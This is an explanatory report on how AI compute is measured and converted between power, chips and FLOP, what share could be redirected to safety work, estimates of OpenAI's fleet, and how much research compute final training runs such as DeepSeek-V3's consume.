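# Measuring redirectable AI compute: what is counted, what can be moved, and what share goes to safety

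## What is counted as AI compute and what redirecting it means

AI compute is the computing capacity that companies use to develop and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, along with the servers, networks and electricity the chips need. The largest developers divide this capacity among training new models, testing ideas for later ones, answering customers' requests, watching for misuse and studying how to make models safer.

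The division among those activities became a policy question in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, asked the US government to develop the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, then made the idea concrete by proposing thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would get incentives to move compute and staff into customer-facing uses or into research on safety and resilience. Such a plan needs an estimate of how much compute a company has and another, harder to obtain, of how much of that compute could actually be moved to a different use.

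### Chips, power, energy and money

An accelerator, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium, is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. The unit of that arithmetic is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as a single multiplication or addition. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers.

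Companies hold mixtures of chips, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the nonprofit research organisation Epoch AI, uses the usual method, which is to divide a chip's peak eight-bit speed by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak speed, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because it compares specifications, not performance. Two fleets with the same H100e can differ substantially in memory and in the network between chips, and some jobs depend more on those than on arithmetic speed.

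An accelerator-hour is one accelerator assigned to a job for one hour, regardless of how much arithmetic it performs, which is measured in FLOP. Utilisation is the useful arithmetic a job performs divided by what its chips could perform at peak in the same time. Large language-model training runs typically reach between 20% and 60%. Accelerator-hours therefore measure the hardware time a job made unavailable to other jobs, including any capacity it left unused.

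Companies and permit offices publish electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), more often than any other figure, but the figure depends on which equipment is counted. IT power is the peak draw of all the computing equipment, while whole-facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. For Nvidia's GB200 servers at full load, Epoch AI estimated that a server draws 1.53 times the power of its accelerators, all the computing equipment draws 1.14 times the power of the servers, and the whole facility draws 1.4 times the power of the computing equipment. Together, these ratios mean that the facility needs 2.44 watts for each watt that goes into an accelerator. Across 96 AI data centres, Epoch AI put whole-facility power at 20 to 50% above IT power.

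Energy is power multiplied by time. Computing equipment that draws 100 MW around the clock uses 876,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) in a year, but few data centres run at full power all year. Uptime Institute's *Capacity allocation and the next generation of AI-era KPIs* (2026) observed that training clusters often stay near their peak for long periods, while machines that answer users behave more like ordinary servers. It is therefore hard to infer the number of chips from electricity use without knowing what the chips were doing, and US data centres have no standard way of reporting that. *Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked Congress to require reports that separate computing from cooling and training from inference (running a finished model to produce output). For now, researchers have to estimate consumption from partial data,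 and their estimates for a single chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours.

Spending on compute can mean the upfront cost of building a data centre or the yearly cost of renting chips, and the two are easy to confuse. In the model described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, building costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion buys servers and networking. For renting, dividing annual spending by the hourly price times the 8,760 hours in a year gives the fleet size. At $2 per H100e-hour, $1 billion a year rents about 57,000 H100e. This estimate is uncertain because the price varies. Long contracts bring discounts, and a company that designs its own chips pays no cloud provider's margin. For Google's in-house chips, Epoch AI's reasoning suggests a cost below $1 per H100e-hour, which would double the fleet size for the same spending.

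### From 100 megawatts to FLOP

A data centre with 100 MW of IT power makes a convenient example. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allots each H100 about 1,450 watts of IT power, which covers the chip and its portion of the server, switches and other equipment. At a utilisation of 40%, measured against the eight-bit peak, the conversion runs as follows:

- 100,000,000 W ÷ 1,450 W ≈ 69,000 H100s
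- 69,000 H100s × 8,760 hours ≈ 600 million accelerator-hours a year
- 600 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year

At the prices above, the site would cost about $3.8 billion to build, and its year of accelerator-hours would rent for about $1.2 billion.

The division by watts goes wrong most often over the boundary. If the 100 MW is the power of the whole building, and the building needs 1.4 times its IT power, the site holds about 49,000 H100s. Dividing by the 700 watts at which Nvidia rates the bare chip gives 143,000, about twice the correct number. The type of chip matters as much, as Epoch AI's figures for three common ones show:

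| Accelerator | IT power per chip | Chips in 100 MW | H100e in 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 69,000 | 69,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 115,000 | 75,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 (per GPU) | 2,090 W | 48,000 | 121,000 |

The hall with the fewest chips has the most computing power, so a count of "GPUs" or "chips" is close to useless for comparing companies. Industry terms add to the confusion. One GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs and a GB200 NVL72 server contains 72, so a press report of 50,000 "GB200s" could mean several different numbers of GPUs.

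Multiplying by 8,760 hours assumes that every chip is installed, working and assigned to a job all year. But Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters between a chip's sale and its first use, and it estimated that only about 69% of the accelerators Google owned at the end of 2025 were operational.

The last line of the conversion is easier to get wrong than the others. Nvidia normally lists speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut for calculations in which half the numbers are zero, and this doubles the speed beyond what most jobs can use. Halving the length of the numbers also roughly doubles the peak, so the same H100 has a sixteen-bit peak of only about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The choice of number length can change a conclusion. IFP's analysis of chip exports put the US advantage over China in computing power produced in 2026 at 21 to 49 times, depending on whether it rated Nvidia's Blackwell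 chips at four-bit or eight-bit speed. Utilisation is usually a guess, and over the ordinary range of 20 to 60%, the 100 MW site performs between 0.9 and 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year.

A single model's training FLOP can also be estimated from the model itself, without hardware data. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI contain an example of each method, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the six-FLOP rule. In the hardware example, a model trained for 370,000 hours on H100s comes to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing by the H100's peak output over those hours implies a utilisation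 of about 49% using the sixteen-bit peak, or 25% using the eight-bit peak.

All these conversions depend on the difference between a stock and a flow. Chips held on 31 December are a stock, and so is a data centre's power capacity. Accelerator-hours, FLOP and megawatt-hours are flows, which accumulate over a period. If a fleet's size is steady, multiplying its year-end chip count by the hours in the year gives nearly the right number of accelerator-hours. But if the fleet triples during the year at a constant growth rate, its average size is only 61% of its year-end size, so the same calculation overstates the year's accelerator-hours by about 65%. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

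The word "used" is similarly ambiguous. Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that developers "use" cover the chips available to them, including idle and rented ones.

### What the chips do

In a large training run, thousands of accelerators work on one model for weeks or months and exchange results continually, so they must be on the same fast network. The developer saves the model's state at regular points, so a stopped run can resume from the last saved copy. The run that produces a released model is called the final training run.

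Researchers prepare for a large training run with experiments, in which they train smaller models to compare data, designs and settings. Companies never release most of these models. Experiments vary in size, and many can wait in a queue, which makes them easier to interrupt than a run that occupies a whole cluster.

Reinforcement learning is training in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it takes up much of the time. Generating a token needs only about a third of the arithmetic of training on one, but the chips generate tokens one after another and spend much of that time waiting for memory, so generation takes more accelerator-hours than one would expect from its FLOP. The purpose of the whole job is training, although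 much of what the machines do during it looks the same as serving customers.

Internal inference serves a company's own staff and software agents. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. When such agents help develop models, their inference is part of research compute, so counting all inference as customer use understates research compute.

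Customer inference answers requests from users and from other companies' software. Demand varies with the time of day, so the company must keep enough capacity for the busy hours or turn some requests away.

Monitoring compute is used to check models and users while they work. Soni reported that a check screens every agent action on Anthropic's internal platform before it takes effect, and that in August this produced more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000. More activity requires more monitoring, so a company that shuts down half its agents also frees some of the machines used to monitor them.

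Idle compute is capacity that is switched off, broken, held as a spare or still waiting for installation. Some of it is kept idle deliberately, because training runs across thousands of chips have regular hardware failures and need replacements at hand, and services for customers need spare capacity in case demand rises.

### When capacity can change use

Redirectable compute is capacity that a company controls and could switch to another named use within a stated time. This is a working definition, not an established statistic. Epoch AI, for instance, estimates the compute that developers have available, which is more than they could move.

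A company can redirect compute only if it controls the machines, whether or not it owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use and still decide what most of it does. SpaceX has agreed to rent out 110,000 GPUs to Google from October 2026, and it will be unable to redirect those chips while the deal lasts, even though it owns them. The hardest cases are machines that cloud companies use to run a developer's models for their own customers. Epoch AI points out that the developer earns revenue from these machines but may not be able to reassign them to research. Including or excluding them changes Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10 to 25%.

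The hardware must also suit the new job. Accelerators scattered over many small sites can serve customers or run small experiments, but they are hard to use for a training run that needs thousands of chips on one network. Memory per chip also limits which models the hardware can run, because a large model has to fit in the combined memory of the machines running it.

Redirecting compute also requires a new job that is ready to run. The job needs its data, its model and a team that has prepared it, and code written for Nvidia GPUs does not run unchanged on Trainium or TPUs. If safety researchers have no experiments ready, chips that were in use will sit idle after the transfer, at least for a while.

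Contracts and security rules can forbid moving compute to other work even when the move is technically simple. A company may have promised reserved capacity to a customer. It may also keep its most sensitive models inside a few secured clusters, so researchers can't study those models on spare machines elsewhere.

Transfer time runs from the decision to move capacity until that capacity does useful work in its new use. Sending the command to stop a job is a small part of it. Operators also have to save the old job's state or let current requests finish, load the new software and model, copy data and bring the new job up to speed. This can take minutes if the software and workload are ready. It takes much longer if the hardware is still in boxes. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, disclosed that installation took about three months from delivery to first revenue, a period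 it had cut to "within weeks" by late 2025. Rewriting software for another make of chip, or waiting for a multi-year contract to run out, can take longer still.

The amount of compute a company can redirect therefore depends on the old use, the new use and the deadline, so there is no single figure for it. The same accelerators can be counted, for example, as a reserve for training and as a reserve for safety experiments, but they can only go to one of them, so adding the two amounts together counts those chips twice.

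### What a safety share divides by what

A safety share is safety compute divided by some larger quantity of compute. Companies have begun to publish such figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of compute as one of three things the public should be able to track. Soni reported that the company's first published safety share was about 6% of research compute in a sample week in July 2026.

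Measuring the share of compute that goes to safety requires rules for both the numerator and the denominator. For the numerator, someone must decide how to classify work that makes a model both safer and more capable (Anthropic counted it as capability work when it advanced the two equally), and whether monitoring compute is safety compute or part of running the service. The denominator could be research compute, all compute used, or the capacity held on a given date, and each requires a decision about idle chips and machines that a cloud partner operates. The numerator and denominator must also use the same unit and period. Dividing a year of accelerator-hours by a count of chips on 31 December does not give a share, and a share in FLOP will differ from a share in accelerator-hours whenever safety jobs run at a different utilisation from other jobs. Even with every rule fixed, the share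 can rise without any additional safety work. If a company pauses a large training run and leaves the chips idle, safety's share of the compute used will rise because the total has fallen.

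## OpenAI's computing capacity as estimated from power, spending and chips

OpenAI has never published a count of its chips, but it is the only leading AI developer to have disclosed its computing capacity in terms of electrical power over several years. Epoch AI used those disclosures to estimate in September 2026 that the company had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

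The power figures come from *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), a blog post by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. She put the company's compute at 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. She was arguing that OpenAI's revenue grows in step with its compute, and she did not explain what the gigawatts measured. OpenAI's chart of the same numbers, which appears in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), shows that they are year-end values and that the 2025 figure was still an estimate.

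### From gigawatts to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI assigned a range to each uncertain input, then used a program to repeatedly draw a value from every range and calculate the resulting fleet. The published estimate is the median result, and the 90% interval excludes the lowest and highest 5% of results. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) acknowledges that some of the ranges involve guesswork. The interval therefore reflects the analysts' judgement and could leave out errors they did not think of.

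OpenAI rounded its power figures to the nearest 0.1 GW, so each could be off by up to 50 MW. That is under 3% of the 2025 figure but a quarter of the 2023 one. Because of rounding alone, OpenAI's power in 2024 could have been from 2.2 to 4.3 times its 2023 level. The analysts also measured the bars in OpenAI's chart, but this added no precision because the bars matched the rounded labels.

Whether OpenAI meant IT power or whole-building power matters more. The analysts gave IT power a 90% probability. For the remaining 10%, they divided the figure by roughly 1.1 to 1.7 to remove cooling and other loads. They favoured IT power because the industry usually quotes it, and because the whole-building reading gives a fleet of just over 1 million H100e, which they found surprisingly low. In its May article, Epoch AI also noted that IT power agreed better with its estimate from OpenAI's spending.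 The spending estimate is therefore a weaker check than it looks, because it had already influenced how the power figures were read.

The analysts also allowed for the true value to be between 10% lower and 20% higher than OpenAI's own total. After all these adjustments, the 1,900 MW became an estimated 1,950 MW of IT power, with an interval of about 1,440 to 2,290 MW.

Estimating the number of chips from megawatts requires knowing which chips OpenAI used. OpenAI does not publish this, so Epoch AI assumed that the mix of chips added each year resembled Nvidia's sales, allowing for the delay between sale and installation. OpenAI used mostly Nvidia chips until the end of 2025, and it reportedly rents them on long contracts, so old chips stay in the fleet as new ones arrive.

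The model divides each addition among chip types in proportion to the total power needed by the chips of each type that Nvidia sold. If Nvidia sold a million H100s needing 1,500 watts each and a million A100s, the previous generation, needing 1,000 watts each, the H100s would account for 60% of the power. The analysts would then treat a 100 MW addition as 60 MW of H100s and 40 MW of A100s, or 40,000 chips of each type.

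By the end of 2025, the model has about 1.48 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) for every chip of the newer Blackwell generation. A simplified version of the calculation, with the GB200 standing for all Blackwell chips, runs as follows:

- 1.48 × 1,453 W + 1 × 2,090 W ≈ 4,240 W
- 1.48 × 1 H100e + 1 × 2.53 H100e ≈ 4.01 H100e
- 4.01 H100e ÷ 0.00424 MW ≈ 945 H100e per MW
- 1,950 MW × 945 H100e per MW ≈ 1.84 million H100e

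The full model gives a lower total, 1.74 million, mainly because it includes OpenAI's remaining A100s, which do much less arithmetic per watt.

In the simplified fleet, Blackwells are 40% of the chips but supply 63% of the computing power. The estimate is therefore sensitive to the assumed installation delay, since a longer delay means fewer Blackwells running by 31 December. Varying the delay within the range Epoch AI considered multiplies the estimate by 0.83 to 1.16.

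Newer chips also explain why OpenAI's computing capacity grew faster than its electricity supply. Between the ends of 2023 and 2025, its electricity supply rose 9.5 times, while Epoch AI estimated that its computing capacity rose about 17 times from 103,000 H100e. Each megawatt supported about 515 H100e at the start and about 920 at the end.

### The estimate from spending

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Such figures become public mostly through press reports. Epoch AI's database of them, *AI companies*, covers yearly running costs but not the upfront cost of building data centres. Epoch AI warns that no single entry is completely reliable, partly because companies keep their accounts differently.

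Because OpenAI's fleet was much larger in December than in January, the analysts estimated the rate of spending at each year-end before dividing it by a rental price. If spending grew steadily, the two annual totals imply a rate of about $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024 and $24.4 billion at the end of 2025. At prices of about $2.30 and $1.70 per H100e-hour, those rates reproduce Epoch AI's results:

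| End of year | Disclosed power | H100e from power (90% interval) | H100e from spending (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | no estimate |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The two medians differ by 6% for 2025, but for 2024 the spending method's median is 32% higher. Epoch AI considers even the 2024 results reasonably consistent, because the spending method's wide interval covers nearly all of the power method's interval. It prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed year-end power directly, while the spending method needs extra assumptions to turn annual totals into an estimate for a single date.

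Dividing compute spending by the H100e-hours estimated from power gives an implied hourly price, which may help explain the 2024 gap. If the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate from 103,000 to 384,000 H100e during 2024, it averaged about 214,000, and spending of $6.8 billion implies a price of about $3.60 per H100e-hour. For 2025, the same calculation gives an average of about 900,000 H100e and a price of about $2.10. One-year rentals of an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024, so the 2025 price is ordinary and the 2024 price looks too high.

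OpenAI may have paid that much. It probably had contracts from 2023, when H100s were scarce, and its fleet still contained many A100s, which have about a third of an H100's eight-bit speed but probably cost more than a third as much to rent. The reported spending may also include storage and other services, which would make the chips look more expensive than they were. Timing could also explain some of the gap. If most of the growth in 2025 spending came late in the year, OpenAI was spending less than $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024, so the spending method overstates its fleet on that date.

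The disagreement over 2024 greatly affects the estimated growth rate. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 4.5 times in 2025 by the power method and 3.2 times by the spending method, so the estimate of its capacity at the end of 2025 is more reliable than any growth trend that includes it.

Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 provides a rougher check. Nvidia wrote that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words. Nvidia gave no percentage, but companies often use 10% of revenue as the threshold for disclosing a large customer. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so OpenAI's fleet would be about 13% of the total, which is compatible with the disclosure.

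### What eight-bit speed leaves out

Both methods give their results in H100e, so both depend on peak eight-bit speed. Chip designers publish this speed, so outsiders can add up the capacity of different chips without knowing what jobs they run. For older chips that cannot do eight-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses peak sixteen-bit speed instead.

The H100e measure doesn't account for differences in memory. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but 141 GB of memory against 80 GB, and each counts as one H100e. Customers pay for the extra memory. Epoch AI cites an August 2025 survey by SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, which put long-term rentals at about $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $1.60 for an H200.

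The count also leaves out networking. One GB200 NVL72 server has the same peak speed as about 182 H100s. But its 72 GPUs exchange data over a single fast network, while the H100s would normally sit in 23 separate servers with slower links between them. For a model too large to fit in one H100 server, network speed can matter more than arithmetic speed.

Memory and networking improved faster than peak speed during 2026, at least for running AI agents. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its eight-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Another estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, is based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory rather than peak speed. By that estimate, the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models.

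The total of 1.74 million H100e is therefore a poor guide to how much capacity OpenAI could use for any particular job. Friar wrote that the company trains its frontier models on premium hardware and runs high-volume work on cheaper machines, so part of the total may be unsuited to a large training run.

### Owning, renting and controlling

Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models on its own machines to serve Azure cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's power figures probably exclude these machines. Its high estimate for them is up to about 25% of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. In May, it had suggested a possible addition of about 25%, with an upper limit of 50%, based on OpenAI's revenue and the compute OpenAI devoted to inference. At 25%, the machines would add about 435,000 H100e and bring the total to nearly 2.2 million.

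The Azure chips that run OpenAI's models should be included in a count of the hardware running those models, but not in a count of redirectable compute unless a contract gives OpenAI the right to reassign them. The financial case for including them has weakened. OpenAI used to receive 20% of the revenue from its models on Azure, but it has received none since renegotiating the arrangement in April 2026.

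Any percentage of OpenAI's compute depends on which total is used. A team that uses 10% of OpenAI's own fleet uses only 8% of the larger total. OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its compute for superalignment, its research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, also means a different number of chips under each definition. Comparisons between companies are less reliable too, because Epoch AI does count the cloud partners' machines that serve Anthropic's models, on the ground that Anthropic pays for them.

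OpenAI rents its chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. A table of owners would count a chip that Microsoft rents to OpenAI under Microsoft, and a table of users would count it under OpenAI, so adding the two tables would count it twice. Epoch AI's *AI chip owners* assigns chips to companies without applying strict legal criteria for ownership, and some of the chips may have several owners.

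As a renter, OpenAI has more control over what its chips do than over how many it has. SemiAnalysis describes five-year contracts as typical for the industry. Friar wrote that OpenAI commits to capacity years in advance, in stages that depend on demand, and that its contracts are flexible "across providers and hardware types". That flexibility helps OpenAI change what it buys next, but it does not establish that the company can return chips it already rents or stop paying for them. If it can't, pausing a job saves little money, and OpenAI has a strong financial reason to reassign the chips quickly.

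### OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used between 10% and 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The world total is uncertain mainly because data centres had not yet switched on all the chips that manufacturers had sold. Companies had bought about 20 million H100e by then. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of these were operational and OpenAI's share was about 11%; if it takes two, about 12 million were operational and its share was about 14%.

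These percentages are based on a fixed OpenAI fleet of 1.7 million H100e, but a longer delay would also leave OpenAI with fewer Blackwells, and so fewer H100e for the same power. Multiplying the estimate by 0.83, the low end of the range for delays, gives about 1.45 million, or 12% of the 12 million. Uncertainty about installation therefore affects the share less than either number alone.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute. Google and Meta owned about a third, and perhaps half of that went to their frontier laboratories. With those laboratories included, the five developers probably still had less than half of the world total. The other chips ran recommendation systems for advertising and social media, models from smaller developers, and systems for images, biology and robotics, among other things.

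A claim about "AI compute" as a whole is therefore mostly about companies and uses outside the leading laboratories. If OpenAI moved a tenth of its fleet to safety research, safety's share of world compute would rise by 1 to 1.5 percentage points. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development in 2025, and counting only that half reduces its share of the world total to between 5 and 7%. A small safety share of world compute would not show that frontier developers neglect safety, because they do not use most of the chips counted.

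However, the leading companies' share was rising. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. As a simple illustration, Epoch AI calculated that if OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of the world's computing power and kept growing a third faster than the world, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. Well before then, the two companies would be competing for most of the chips that manufacturers could produce.

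### Growth during 2026

The newest H100e estimate for OpenAI is for December 2025, so the growth of its compute since then has to be estimated from spending and forecasts. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* also estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was tripling each year, while Anthropic's was quadrupling.

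Third-party forecasts in the May article put OpenAI's capacity at 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. If everything it added during the year were GB200s, that capacity would equal 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e. Epoch AI expected computing power to grow roughly fourfold, which gives about 7 million.

The $50 billion gives a lower estimate. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, it would rent an average of 3.4 million H100e over the year, which implies about 5.5 million at year-end if the fleet tripled steadily. But rental prices had risen by about 30% by May, and if OpenAI paid the increase on its whole fleet, the year-end figure would fall to 4.3 million. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than 4 to 7 million.

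The method that worked for 2025 will also need changes, because OpenAI no longer relies so heavily on Nvidia. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) lists suppliers including AMD, Broadcom, Amazon's cloud division and Cerebras, which makes chips for fast inference. It also reports the first test results from Jalapeño, an inference chip OpenAI designed. Nvidia's sales mix cannot show how many non-Nvidia chips OpenAI has. OpenAI could move inference chips between serving customers and running internal agents more easily than between serving customers and training models.

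OpenAI's announced contracts are much larger than its operating fleet. In August 2026 it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That is more than five times the total power OpenAI used at the end of 2025, but the company forecast only "low double-digit" gigawatts for its entire fleet in 2027.

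In November OpenAI contracted for another 457 MW of AMD chips over six years from the cloud company TensorWave, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026). ServerNews, a Russian trade publication, reported in *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* that first access would come in the first half of 2027 and full deployment by early 2028, so none of this capacity could have been redirected in 2026.

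## How much research compute goes into the final training run

At the three companies for which analysts could make an estimate, most research compute went into work other than the final training runs, which produce the models the public sees. The size of a company's chip fleet gives little indication of how many of its chips are training the next flagship model.

The best-documented final training run is that of DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that it took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. At $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to about $5.6 million. DeepSeek cautioned that this figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data, but many commentators still treated it as the cost of developing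 the model.

### DeepSeek-V3's hours converted to FLOP

The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* breaks down the GPU-hours in DeepSeek's training run. Pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text, took 2.66 million. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000, and the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at the end took only 5,000. The cluster had 2,048 H800 GPUs, so the run occupied it for about 57 days.

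The six-FLOP rule gives the arithmetic that the chips performed. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of them for any one token. In V3's case 37 billion are active at a time, and only those belong in the calculation:

- 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP performed
- 2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ≈ 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP possible at the sixteen-bit peak
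- 3.3 ÷ 9.9 ≈ 33% utilisation

Using all 671 billion parameters in the first line would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times what the cluster could have performed even at its peak eight-bit speed.

The 33% utilisation figure is slightly too low because it counts only the 14.8 trillion pre-training tokens but divides by hours that include the later stages. Using only the pre-training hours gives about 35%. The six-FLOP rule also leaves out some of the arithmetic that relates the tokens in a text to one another, so the true utilisation was a little higher still.

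The choice of peak speed makes a much bigger difference. DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy arithmetic with eight-bit numbers, which its H800 chips process faster, but analysts disagree about how much faster. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* assumed that the H800s were plug-in cards with a peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The Next Platform presumed that they were the faster modules built into servers. Those modules match the H100's peak speeds except in 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses.

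| Peak speed assumed for the H800 | FLOP possible in 2.788 million hours | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen-bit, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 33.1% |
| Eight-bit, plug-in card, 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 21.8% |
| Eight-bit, server module, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 16.5% |

All three rows describe the same run and the same 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The result is wrong only if someone combines the utilisation from one row with the peak from another. For example, multiplying the H100's eight-bit peak by 33% would double the estimate of V3's training compute.

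DeepSeek's training job had all 2,048 chips for the whole period, so a utilisation of 33% also doesn't mean that the other two-thirds of the cluster was free to lend out. Most of the unused capacity was lost in short waits for memory and for results from other chips.

### What the $5.6 million left out

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the slower H20. DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, the Chinese investment fund behind it, and the two used them for trading, inference, training and research. On that estimate, the V3 cluster was about 4% of these GPUs. If all 50,000 had been available for a full year, the V3 training run would have used 0.6% of their accelerator-hours.

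SemiAnalysis made its estimate from outside the company and didn't say how the chips were divided among those four uses, so we can't treat the other 96% as research for V3. But the company trained its flagship model on 4% of its chips, which clearly left it able to do a lot of other work at the same time.

The published $294,000 cost of R1, a reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, covers even less. It excludes the training of V3, which cost about 19 times as much. According to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*, the company trained R1 for 80 hours on 512 H800s. That is about 41,000 accelerator-hours, or $82,000 at $2 an hour, so the $294,000 must either cover more than this run or be based on a much higher hourly price. DeepSeek also acknowledged using older A100 chips for early experiments with smaller models.

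### Final runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

To find what share of research compute a final run takes, an analyst needs the company's total research spending, which companies rarely publish. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, had to disclose theirs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, combined those disclosures with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI:

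| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data (training data that a model writes), and unreleased models. Companies pay for a model's development months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu matched each period's spending with the models released one quarter later. They counted a base model's training only once, even if the company released both the base model and a fine-tuned version.

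Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each Chinese model by running the V3 calculation in reverse. They divided the model's training FLOP by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation to get chip-hours, then multiplied those by an hourly rental price of $1.50 to $3. They assumed a utilisation of 15 to 35% for pre-training and a much lower one for reinforcement learning, which their article gives as 5 to 20% in one place and 1 to 10% in another.

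V3 shows how wide the resulting ranges are. If DeepSeek had published the model's size and tokens but not its hours, the extremes of the pre-training assumptions would have put the cost between $4 million and $18 million. DeepSeek's own figure of $5.6 million is near the bottom because V3's utilisation was close to the top of the assumed range. Adding up many models doesn't average out this kind of error, since Denain and Wu assumed that utilisation and prices would be high or low across all of a company's models.

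MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video generator, Hailuo. The training compute for one version, Hailuo 02, could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving the Hailuo family out of the final runs reduces MiniMax's share to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This understates the share for MiniMax's other models, because the denominator still includes research spending on Hailuo.

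The denominators have problems too. Z.ai's $216 million covers only fees to outside compute providers, but the company also owns and leases some equipment, so its true share for final runs is probably below 12.3%. For MiniMax, a separate comparison by Epoch AI puts research compute at $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025, which is more than Denain and Wu's total for four quarters that include those three. If the larger figure is right and counts the same things, MiniMax's share is also below 22.6%.

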